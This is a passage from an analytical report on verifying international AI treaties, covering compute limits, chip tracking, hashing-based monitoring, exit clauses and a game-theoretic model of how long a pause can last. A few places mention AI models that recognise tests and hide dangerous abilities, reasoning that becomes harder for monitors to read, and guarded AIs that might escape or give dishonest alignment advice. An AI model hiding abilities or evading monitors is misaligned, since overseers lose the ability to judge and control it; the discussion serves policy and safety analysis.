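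Governments could avoid guessing at a threshold by setting it at the level of today's best models. *AI breakout time*, an essay written shortly before the September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi, suggests either freezing each company at its current level or letting the others catch up with the leader but go no further. The first version would preserve the leader's advantage, so a country that is behind would have little reason to sign. The second would require the leader to give up its lead. Under either version, the parties would still need to measure whether a new model was better than the old ones.

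### A judgment of risk

Regulators in other industries sometimes limit the risk itself. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 a year. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that AI developers could similarly be required to keep risks below set levels. A developer would identify what could go wrong, assess how likely it is and give evidence that the precautions are enough, in a structured argument called a safety case.

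In principle, a threshold based on estimated risk tracks danger best, because assessors can consider anything that matters, including a model's abilities, who can use it and how well its developer guards it. But it is hard to produce an estimate that a rival would believe. Showing from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that a reactor meets the American safety goal would take about 30,000 reactor-years without damage. Nuclear engineers can instead estimate the risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, but nobody has comparable figures for AI systems deceiving their operators.

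Experts therefore disagree widely. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, which Scher and colleagues cite, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. Given this disagreement, officials could justify almost any decision about a particular model, and a government that wanted to keep training could easily find qualified people to support it.

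A developer could also write its safety case to satisfy the assessors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in November 2026 for laws that require independent audits of companies' risk reports. Mowshowitz supports the idea but doubts that anyone can specify the reports well enough to stop a determined company from gaming them. He accuses Anthropic of already keeping one safety framework to satisfy a Californian law and another for its real decisions. External evaluators who work inside a company might help, but he notes that companies have withheld some access to protect trade secrets.

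### Combining the measures

Two governments that distrust each other can still agree on a count of chips, so a breach of a compute limit is relatively hard to deny. They are much less likely to agree on whether a model carries a 1% or a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, although that risk is what they care about. Capability tests and perplexity fall in between, because the parties could agree on a test and repeat it but might still dispute what the result means.

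Using more than one measure helps, but how much depends on whether a model is stopped for exceeding any one limit or only for exceeding all of them. Suppose a compute limit catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, while a capability test catches 80% and wrongly flags 5%, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule for stopping a model | Dangerous models stopped | Harmless models stopped |
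|---|---|---|
| It exceeds the compute limit | 90% | 10% |
| It reaches the tripwire in a test | 80% | 5% |
| Both | 72% | 0.5% |
| Either | 98% | 14.5% |

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty follows the "both" rule, because it tests only models above the compute threshold. This keeps testing affordable and spares most harmless models, but a dangerous small model with a new design would go untested. As algorithms improve, more of the dangerous models will fall below the threshold. The "either" rule is safer but would stop many more harmless models. Companies would oppose it, and governments would have to test small models too.

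A treaty could reduce this conflict by using one measure to correct another. Scher and colleagues propose that the technical body evaluate models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and use the results to adjust the compute limits. Perplexity on a verifier's own test text could also guide these adjustments. If models trained with 10^23 FLOP predicted that text as well as models trained with 3 × 10^23 FLOP had a year earlier, the compute limit would have to fall to a third of its previous level. The verifier would compare scores on the same text, so it would not need to know which score is dangerous. Capability tests would still be needed to catch improvements made after pretraining.

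More measures give the parties more to argue about, so the treaty would need a default for each in case they disagree. Compute is the best basis for an automatic ban because it is the hardest to dispute and applies before training starts. A capability test could pause a model that the compute limit had allowed, until the parties agreed to lift the pause. Judgments of risk are safest to use when deciding whether to loosen a limit, since the limit would stay in place if the parties disagreed. But either government could then keep the limit in force indefinitely by refusing to be persuaded.

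## Checking limits on AI from outside

An inspector who can't see a training run from outside a building can still count the chips it needs. Koopmanschap and Barten's July 2026 taxonomy divides the enforcement of a compute limit into three tasks: getting every new chip into a monitored data centre, finding the chips that already exist, and making sure monitored chips aren't used to break the rules. They sorted the measures in eight published proposals by task and found that the third task gets most of the attention. Two of the proposals, one by Al Ramiah and colleagues and one by Aguirre, contain no measure for finding hidden chips.

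### Counting new chips

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it through testing, packaging and installation in a monitored building. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today, because nobody could build a factory for frontier chips in secret and governments could halt production as a last resort. But only three of the eight proposals include factory inspections, and inspectors would also need access to China's own producers.

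Existing export controls show how many chips can be smuggled without such tracking. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. A treaty might recover some of these chips, since China could declare them in return for an amnesty.

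### Finding the chips that already exist

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Knowing who owns a chip does not show where it is, and Epoch has identified facilities holding only 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large sites. Of the 4.5 million chips without a traced owner, it attributes about 1.1 million to China. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

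A verifier could treat this as a problem in accounting. If factories have made $P$ chips, owners have scrapped $S$ and inspectors have located $L$, the number still missing is

$$H=P-S-L.$$

Even if the production records are wrong by only 1%, about 200,000 chips could be missing without anyone noticing, enough for twenty facilities with 10,000 chips each.

Satellites can help find large data centres, because these need conspicuous cooling equipment. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions with the time each site would need to reach the compute limits in three of the training bans researchers have proposed. It assumes that each chip runs at a full capacity of 10^15 operations a second, though real training runs are slower.

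| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of this size | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months | 3 years | 317 years |

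One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed every smaller one. Electricity records are also of little use for finding small sites. There are perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, few enough that inspectors could visit them all, along with the smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines that also draw steady power. But millions of ordinary businesses each use at least as much electricity as a 0.1 MW site, so a data centre that small would not stand out.

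Satellites could do much of the checking for a ban on training runs above 10^27 FLOP, because a single site too small for them to find would need more than three years to reach that limit. They would be of little use for the 10^24 FLOP ban that Scher and colleagues propose, because a container of chips could do that much training in four months.

These figures are also for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say that a determined state might conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult. But their 10 MW figure rests on a single public study, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using images together with other methods, as an independent check on permits and company announcements.

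### What the missing chips could do

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the US nonprofit AI Futures Project, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and check each other's compliance. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group estimates the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres too big to hide, and sellers' customer records would lead to most of the others.

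According to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), the scenario itself uses a slightly different figure. After a year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute. Companies that bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them first. Within the year, inspectors account for the holdings of every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. They still cannot trace about 1% of sales. Satellite images reveal half of the chips from those sales, and governments offer cash and an amnesty for the rest.

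Both figures are projections. Epoch has traced 78%, and reaching 98.5% would require sellers in both countries to disclose their records. The chips would also have to be in the recorded locations.

If 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001% of the total, the scenario's world has about 280 million, and the untraced 1.5% would be 4.2 million. Running together at full capacity, those chips would pass 10^27 FLOP in less than three days. Tracing 98.5% of chips therefore can't show that nobody is breaking a compute limit.

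The AI Futures Project argues instead that the hidden project would fall too far behind to matter. The monitored data centres would have about 66 times as much computing power. Alexander reports the group's calculation that a country using the hidden 1.5% to build military AI would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That would leave about ten years to respond, even if inspectors never found the chips.

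That estimate depends on how quickly better algorithms reach the hidden project. The plan tries to limit their spread by favouring larger computers over new algorithms, because governments can't withdraw an algorithm once people know it, as they can shut down a data centre. But the plan also requires companies to publish almost all their AI research so that outsiders can check it for danger, and the hidden project could read it too. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every eight months, as in the earlier example, it would fall by a factor of about 33,000 in ten years. The ten-year estimate would hold only if restrictions on algorithms slowed that fall a great deal.

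### Six layers of evidence

Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) drew on 18 expert interviews in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* to work out how states could check projects that use thousands of chips for months. An operator would declare its work, and a verifier would have to confirm that the declaration is true, that the declared models have the required properties, that known data centres are doing nothing else, and that there are no hidden ones. The verifier could use six layers of evidence for these checks.

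| Layer | What it could detect | What it could miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | What each chip ran, in the most detail | Tampering by a supplier or a state | Some versions are common, but none is secure enough yet, and owners may have to replace older chips |
| Taps on the network between chips | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | Activity that someone has disguised as declared work | Needs development, though some versions would fit existing chips |
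| Sensors, such as power meters | More computing than the operator declared | Code and data designed to fool the checks | Needs development and a trusted cluster for analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any breach that staff know about | A project with few, loyal staff | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews with staff | Accounts that contradict each other | People who lie well | Could start with little preparation |
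| National intelligence | Any breach, including hidden sites | Well-kept secrets | Exists, but other countries can't easily check its findings |

Baker and colleagues think that a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance on its own, but they expect states to be able to get around the three technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. In the meantime, several weak layers together can make detection likely. If each of the six had an independent 30% chance of exposing a breach, the chance that at least one would expose it is $1-0.7^6$, or 88%. The last three are probably not independent, though, because a small and loyal staff could defeat all of them at once. If those three count as a single layer, the chance falls to 76%.

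A device that monitors chips may also leak secrets, and one that can switch them off gives its controller power over another country's AI. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of such a switch.

### Confirming a computation without seeing it

A data centre's traffic contains customers' messages and trade secrets, so its owner won't simply hand it over. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to check it afterwards. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a full system built on the same idea:

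1. Taps on the cables compute a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the data.
2. The verifier receives the hashes, while the owner keeps the data.
3. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the owner must produce the data that match them.
4. Computers with no outside connection repeat the calculation and release only an answer that both sides agreed on beforehand, for example whether an approved model produced a given output.

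Each side would build some of the equipment and check the other's results, so neither would have to trust the other's chips. Both sides would still need guards, cameras and inspections to stop anyone from rewiring the taps.

Random checks work well against cheating on a large scale. If a share $f$ of the work is illicit and the verifier checks $n$ samples, the chance of catching at least one illicit item is

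$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

If one item in 1,000 is illicit, a verifier needs 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of finding one. If one in a million is illicit, the verifier needs 3 million samples for the same chance. That may be practical, since Cankaya expects an automated system to screen millions of items a day.

Estimates of when this could be ready vary. Alexander says technology to monitor the data centres would take one to two years. Cankaya's goal is a system that governments could install within weeks or months, using existing parts, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists problems that could delay it, including that manufacturers may be unable to make enough taps that can handle the traffic. Amodo Design, a hardware firm working on prototypes for Plan A, has graded 17 pieces of engineering that the approach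 needs. According to *Fides*, an open-source test version of such a tap, Amodo rated only four as active and six as not started.

Money seems to be a smaller obstacle. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project, estimated that the first monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars. After that, monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

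### False alarms

A mismatched hash shows that something went wrong, but not what caused it. The owner may have cheated, a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in memory, or the checking software may have a bug. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. If the verifier treats every mismatch as a breach, false alarms will soon wreck the agreement, but if owners can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, cheating becomes much safer.

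Suppose the verifier checks 3 million items a day and one honest item in a million fails by accident. An honest owner then causes three alarms a day on average. If one item in a million is also illicit, the average rises to six. An honest owner would still cause six or more alarms about one day in 12, so a single day with that many is weak evidence of cheating. Over a month, however, an honest owner would cause about 90 alarms and a cheating owner about 180, a difference too large to be explained by chance.

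The verifier can draw that conclusion only if both sides know how often the equipment fails when no one is cheating, so they need to test it together before the agreement depends on it. Even then, the statistics would show only that something was wrong, and a government would still have to decide whether a rival was cheating or had a faulty batch of taps. Cankaya recommends agreeing in advance on a series of steps in which the owner discloses more and more until the cause is clear.

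### Certifying what a model can do

A treaty might also require developers to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability or meets a safety condition. A brief by scientific advisers to the United Nations (2025) includes test results among the things that verification could cover. Hashes could show that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test and is the same model that the developer later put into use, so a developer could not test one model and release another.

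Verifying that a model scored below a limit would not show that the model is safe. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors can verify the score without knowing whether the limit addresses the danger. The problem is worse if the model can detect that it is being tested, because it may then behave differently than it would in use.

Suppose that 20% of models at a certain level are dangerous, that harmless models always pass a test, and that the test catches 90% of dangerous ones. The chance that a model that passes is dangerous is

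$$\frac{0.2\times0.1}{0.2\times0.1+0.8}\approx 2.4\%.$$

If half of the dangerous models recognise the test and hide the ability, this rises to 12%. Repeating the test would normally help a lot, but here it lowers the figure only to 11%, because the same models hide the ability again.

Testers have been able to look for such behaviour in a model's written reasoning, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that this reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. This is awkward for treaty drafters too, because Cankaya's first example of a rule governments might agree on is that developers keep this reasoning readable.

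Successfully carrying out a dangerous task in a test therefore shows that a model is capable of it, which is a sound basis for stopping its release, but failing at the task does not show that the model is incapable of it.

### Whether to start now

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a commentary published in AI Frontiers in August 2026, argues that governments don't need to wait for any of this technology. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside each other's leading AI companies, with permission to read messages, code and records of computer use, and to question staff. Most of these companies already log their experiments and record what employees do on their screens. The commentary compares these inspections with earlier ones in which Russian and American inspectors counted each other's warheads by hand.

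The plan gives up the secrecy that the taps are meant to protect. AI Frontiers replies that little would change because states can already steal these secrets through hackers, bribed employees or spyware in hardware. That is partly true, but inspectors could legally read everything, while spies get only fragments and risk being caught. Coe and Vaynman's argument that states refuse inspections which reveal too much applies especially here, because the same laboratories may do military work. Inspectors at known companies would also miss undeclared sites, so the plan still depends on counting chips.

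Interpreting what inspectors find is a harder problem. A warhead is easy to recognise, but an inspector reading a company's records would have to judge whether an experiment makes models safer or more capable, and many do both. AI Frontiers would allow further training that improves safety as long as it doesn't make a model much more capable, but it gives no figure for "much". Inspectors might also use the company's own AI agents to search its records, but the company could have trained those agents to overlook things. A regulator who suspects a breach would also have to decide whether to say so, knowing that an accusation could end the agreement and that a mistaken one would embarrass the regulator's own government.

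How much this matters depends on the rule. Inspectors need very little judgment to confirm that a data centre is switched off, and Koopmanschap and Barten would fall back on shutdowns wherever monitoring leaves doubt. Plan A also starts with a simple rule, a pause on all new training while companies keep running existing models. But confirming that a busy data centre isn't training anything already requires some of the new devices. Governments could begin with rules of this kind, using chip records, satellites and inspectors, though keeping chips idle is expensive. They cannot yet verify rules that allow some training and forbid the rest without exposing secrets or arguing over the evidence.

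Drafters could make those arguments less dangerous by not requiring a finding of guilt before the first response. If an owner couldn't explain a mismatch within a set number of days, the affected servers would shut down until it could. Honest owners would sometimes lose a few days of computing because of a faulty tap, but nobody would have to accuse a rival government of cheating to stop a suspicious training run.

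## End dates and exit conditions in proposed AI agreements

Most researchers who propose limits on AI training expect governments to lift them one day, because a permanent ban would mean giving up the benefits of more powerful models. Past treaties offer little guidance on how to do this. Finke reviewed the exit terms of eight arms control and environmental agreements and found that none included a test for when the treaty had achieved its purpose and could end. The terms mainly set out how a state can leave before then.

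An AI agreement could include a relaxation condition, which loosens the limits once the parties meet it. The condition determines what developers must achieve before they can train larger models, and who can stop them if the parties disagree.

### Seven conditions for loosening a limit

Finke grades seven possible conditions on four qualities. Accuracy is how well a condition tracks the real risk, even when companies try to satisfy it without making AI safer. Verifiability is how clearly the parties can tell whether they have met it. Sovereignty is how much freedom a state keeps to change its mind, and precedent is how well similar conditions have worked before.

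| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the limit lasts until all parties agree to end it | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
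| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties settle later | – | – | High | Medium |

Finke considers accuracy the most important quality, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Governments that feared AI less would care more about keeping their freedom to leave.

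Only progress in preparedness gets a high grade for accuracy. It covers both AI safety research and society's ability to cope with cyberattacks or mass unemployment. But someone has to decide how much progress is enough. A council of experts could estimate the chance of catastrophe, but a government that weighed the dangers differently might resent having to follow the council's verdict.

A narrower test would be easier to apply, but its results could be misleading. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers in ten test cases. No tester succeeded in all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that loosened its limits after the first result would have loosened them too early.

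A count of AI incidents would be a simpler exit condition. One database recorded 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. But anyone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose. A few years with few incidents under a cap on training would also be little evidence of what more powerful models would do without the cap.

A single global project could develop AI cautiously because it would have no competitors. But if the treaty required a particular state to take part before the limits could loosen, that state could keep them in place by staying out.

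### Five years, then a decision

Nobody can yet define adequate preparedness, so Finke recommends that governments limit training first and later settle the conditions for relaxing the limits. The ozone treaties did the reverse, beginning with research and adding limits later.

The agreement would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would draft conditions covering AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would have to approve these conditions, because some governments might find them too strict and others too lax. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

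A party could also leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke bases this period on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement has acquired enough chips to match the leading signatories and starts building a data centre to house those chips. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. A signatory that gave notice when construction began could therefore resume training by the time the data centre was ready. If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

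This leaves no time to notice the construction. A signatory that found out two months late would still be bound for two months after the site opened. But between signatories, a short notice period gives little advantage to the one that leaves first. If the United States gave notice on Monday and China on Tuesday, China would be free to resume training one day after the United States.

The default after five years is a bigger weakness. A government that wanted to resume training would only have to reject every proposed condition and refuse an extension. Because Finke provides for only one extension, the repeated-game model implies that cooperation would break down before the end. Finke suggests a chosen group of signatories could approve the conditions for everyone. That would stop smaller states from blocking a decision, but the United States and China would presumably both insist on being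 in the group.

### A ban with no end date

By contrast, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has unlimited duration. The researchers think the halt might need to last for decades. Their main concern is alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals people intend for it. They want governments to solve this before anyone builds superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every intellectual task.

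They suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once several conditions hold:

- Alignment researchers have solved problems successfully for years.
- Experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence.
- Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous AI.
- A globally monitored project is ready to proceed with caution.

But these conditions do not appear in the articles on revision and duration. To end the ban, the Executive Council would have to amend the treaty by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the ban in force even if every condition held. All parties would meet every three years to review the treaty, but only the council could amend it.

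Deadlock would therefore preserve the limits under this draft but end them under Finke's plan. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. They prefer an open-ended pause because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and leaders can still end a long pause early if they decide that doing so is safe. However, a government that no longer believed in the danger would remain bound, so it might leave or cheat.

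A state could withdraw from the agreement if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, but it would have to give 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to hand over or permanently disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, under supervision. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining parties could sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, attack its data centres.

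A state that leaves the agreement to build more powerful AI has little reason to give up its chips first, and attacking the United States or China could start a nuclear war. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger options that are not in the draft, such as switches that let each country permanently disable the other's chips, or moving important data centres to third countries that could seize them. These would make leaving much less useful, but each power would have to give other countries the means to cripple its AI industry.

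### Plan A and its years

*AI 2040: Plan A* is less strict. In this scenario, which the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction, the United States and China slow AI development together and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The table combines Gan's summary of the dates with Scott Alexander's account in Astral Codex Ten.

| Step | Year in the scenario | What it depends on |
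|---|---|---|
| The United States and China make a deal | 2029 | A decision by both governments |
| Companies train stronger models below a shared ceiling | Early 2030s | Both countries raising the ceiling together |
| Development pauses | 2035 | Models reaching the level of top human experts |
| AI systems take control of matters such as nuclear weapons | About 2040 | Near-certainty that these systems are aligned |
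| Development of superintelligence begins | 2040 | An alignment method that also works for superintelligence |

The later steps depend on conditions, and the years are imagined dates for when governments might meet them. Rodriguez and Cox write that the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Alexander writes that the 2040 start is there for the sake of the story, and that people should wait until 2100 if the AI systems advise it.

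This leaves open who decides that the systems are aligned. Expert-level AI would do most of the alignment research, so governments would depend on advice from systems they did not yet fully trust. The plan would keep these systems in guarded data centres, where AI from other companies and countries would watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Guarding a system may stop it from escaping, but it doesn't show a government whether the system's advice about alignment is honest.

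Alexander also thinks the deal should achieve its purpose within a decade or two. Otherwise it could collapse, a country could build dangerous AI on hidden chips, or training could become too cheap for inspectors to police. The agreement might therefore fail before the condition for ending the pause is met.

Some critics want a much longer halt, called Plan S. In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, a team member calls Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

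### How long the authors expect the deal to last

The team behind Plan A does not expect governments to adopt it. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that its members individually give the plan a 3% to 15% chance of happening. Rodriguez and Cox report a range of 5% to 20% for Plan A "or something like it". According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo, who heads the project, has revised his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

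According to Friedman, the authors also estimate a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk were constant, it would be about 6.3% a year, and an agreement made in 2029 would have a 49% chance of surviving intact to 2040 and a 25% chance of surviving to 2050. A condition that allows the pause to continue until alignment is solved protects against restarting too early, but the longer the agreement has to last, the more likely it is to fail.

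The real risk would probably peak when governments change. The United States will hold presidential elections in 2032 and 2036, so the deal might have to survive under presidents who had no part in making it. Friedman also doubts that the two countries could agree on how to share the gains, a disagreement that inspectors can't settle. Plan A offers China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington may not accept. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

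The collapse of an AI agreement could leave the world in more danger than before the deal. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that Plan A pauses software progress from about 2030 while computing power keeps growing, by roughly 100 times by 2033 and another 100 times by 2040. If the deal failed in 2040, developers would resume the race with 10,000 times as much computing power. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* adds that a pause which failed to reduce the risk might also use up the leader's advantage over its rivals and the political will for another pause. It still says that even a simple slowdown is probably better than none.

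Kokotajlo proposes destroying the data centres built after the deal if it breaks down, so that the race would resume roughly where it stopped. According to Friedman, the plan would put some Chinese data centres in Canada and some American ones in Mongolia to make them vulnerable. Friedman objects that this could encourage a country to strike first or seize the equipment in a crisis, because whoever waited might lose everything. Nuclear deterrence is more stable because each side can hide enough weapons to retaliate after an attack.

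### Why the time to respond shrinks

Growing computing power creates a problem even while both countries honour a pause. Gan models a leader and a follower that have both stopped making their AI more capable. Their computing power still doubles every six months because companies keep building data centres to serve customers. In the model, quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research, so the speed at which a secret project could work doubles every year.

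Let $F$ be the leader's level of capability and $F_B$ the follower's. If the follower secretly resumes development, its progress while it remains behind is

$$\frac{dF_B}{dt}=a_B\,e^{\gamma t}\,\frac{\phi(F_B)}{\phi(0)}+\delta\,(F-F_B).$$

The first term is the follower's own research. It starts at speed $a_B$, grows at rate $\gamma$ as computing power increases, and speeds up further as better AI helps with research, an effect that $\phi$ measures. The second term is knowledge that spreads from the leader and closes a share $\delta$ of the remaining gap each month.

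If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed $a$ and the gap is $G_0$ when the leader stops, the follower catches up after

$$T=\frac{1}{\delta}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\delta G_0}{a}\right).$$

In Gan's main scenario, the follower starts six months behind. If knowledge from the leader closes 13.3% of the gap each month and at first accounts for about 80% of the follower's progress, the ratio $\delta G_0/a$ is about 3.9 and $T$ is about 12 months.

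Gan's full model also starts at 12 months but includes the growth in computing power. If the follower waits a year before cheating, it needs only 8.61 months to catch up, and if it waits two years, it needs 5.74. The gap between the two countries' AI models hasn't changed, so a government that watched only the gap would not notice that it had less time to react.

The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. If this window shrinks during the agreement, a detection standard can become outdated. Suppose inspectors promise to discover any secret project within a year, which is just fast enough at the start. If the follower cheats in month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, they have kept their promise, but the follower is already ahead.

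### What monitoring has to achieve, and what countries will pay

Gan combines this window with a game in which each government decides whether to pause or advance. Each values survival at 1 and full control over advanced AI at 4. If both make the same choice, they share control equally. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Pausing reduces a government's payoff by 0.2 and advancing by 0.8.

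| What happens | Payoff to a country |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other never responds | $0.8\times5-0.8=3.2$ |
| Both pause | $0.9\times3-0.2=2.5$ |
| Both race | $0.6\times3-0.8=1.0$ |
| It keeps waiting while the other advances | $0.8\times1-0.2=0.6$ |

A country that discovers a secret advance in time does better by restarting (1.0) than by waiting (0.6), so its threat to restart is credible.

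Let $m$ be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a secret advance, and $w$ the response window in months. The chance that a project escapes notice for the whole window is $e^{-mw}$. Cheating doesn't pay if

$$2.5\ \ge\ (1-e^{-mw})\times1.0+e^{-mw}\times3.2,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad m\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(2.2/1.5)}{w}\approx\frac{0.383}{w}.$$

This is the deterrence bound, and it rises as the window shrinks. Monitoring also costs each country $27m$, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from a joint pause compared with a race. That gives the participation bound:

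$$m\ \le\ \frac{2.5-1.0}{27}\approx0.0556.$$

Both bounds can hold only if the window is at least $0.383/0.0556$, or 6.89 months. Gan calls this the critical window.

| Month of the pause | Response window, months | Monitoring needed, $m$ | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
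| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The window reaches its critical length in month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but monitoring would cost so much that both countries would prefer the race, which has a payoff of 1.0.

Deterrence in this model also leaves cheating with a good chance of success. At the start, a secret project has only a 32% chance of exposure within the window. That is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would require a monitoring rate of 0.19, more than three times what either country would pay for. A government that feared losing its position permanently might not accept a higher risk than that 10%.

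### What moves the date

Gan changes the assumptions to see how long cooperation could last in a planned 36-month pause.

| Change to the main example | Cooperation is possible until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | Month 14.8 |
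| Restarting takes two months | Month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

In the main example, the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If it matches the leader's safety research, the simulated risk of catastrophe over the 36-month pause falls by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk in the game, which raises the value of the joint pause from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting, and the countries will pay more for monitoring. Together these changes reduce the critical window to 5.44 months.

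A fixed restart date can protect the last months of a pause, because too little time remains for a secret project to catch up before both countries restart on schedule. With cheaper monitoring, this protection begins at month 31.8, when the period the game covers ends. In the main example, a pause of no more than about 26 months would have this protection from month 18.9 onwards, when the follower still needs 6.89 months to catch up. The date helps only if both countries are ready to restart safely when it arrives.

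### Which parts are assumptions

None of these dates is an estimate of how long a real agreement would last. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from judgments by the AI Futures Project, and the spread of knowledge in the model is inferred from them. The monitoring cost of 27 is also a chosen number and can't be converted into dollars. It leaves out false alarms and the risk that inspectors will learn military secrets.

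The game also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. Yet in Gan's simulation, a leader that waits the full 36 months while the follower cheats from the first day is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The follower loses its source of outside knowledge once it moves ahead, and its own research is much slower. If all that mattered were reaching that level first, being overtaken would not be decisive. The model therefore fits best if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it to attack.

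A very dangerous technology gives both countries more reason to pause, but it can also make them less willing to punish a violation. The simulation behind the model puts the risk of catastrophe in a race at 80%, twice the figure in the game. With the simulated risks, a leader that discovered cheating would at first rather wait than race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. Safety research during the pause makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation is then possible only until month 10.4.

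The general result depends much less on these numbers. If computing power grows during a pause and a secret project can use it, the project will need less time to catch up. The size of that effect, and whether governments can offset it with better monitoring, are uncertain.

### A five-year pause

Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, far beyond any of the dates in Gan's main examples. In a version with slower AI progress, cooperation still stops being worthwhile after month 19.1, even when the planned pause is doubled to 72 months. A longer treaty term doesn't give a country more time to respond to cheating.

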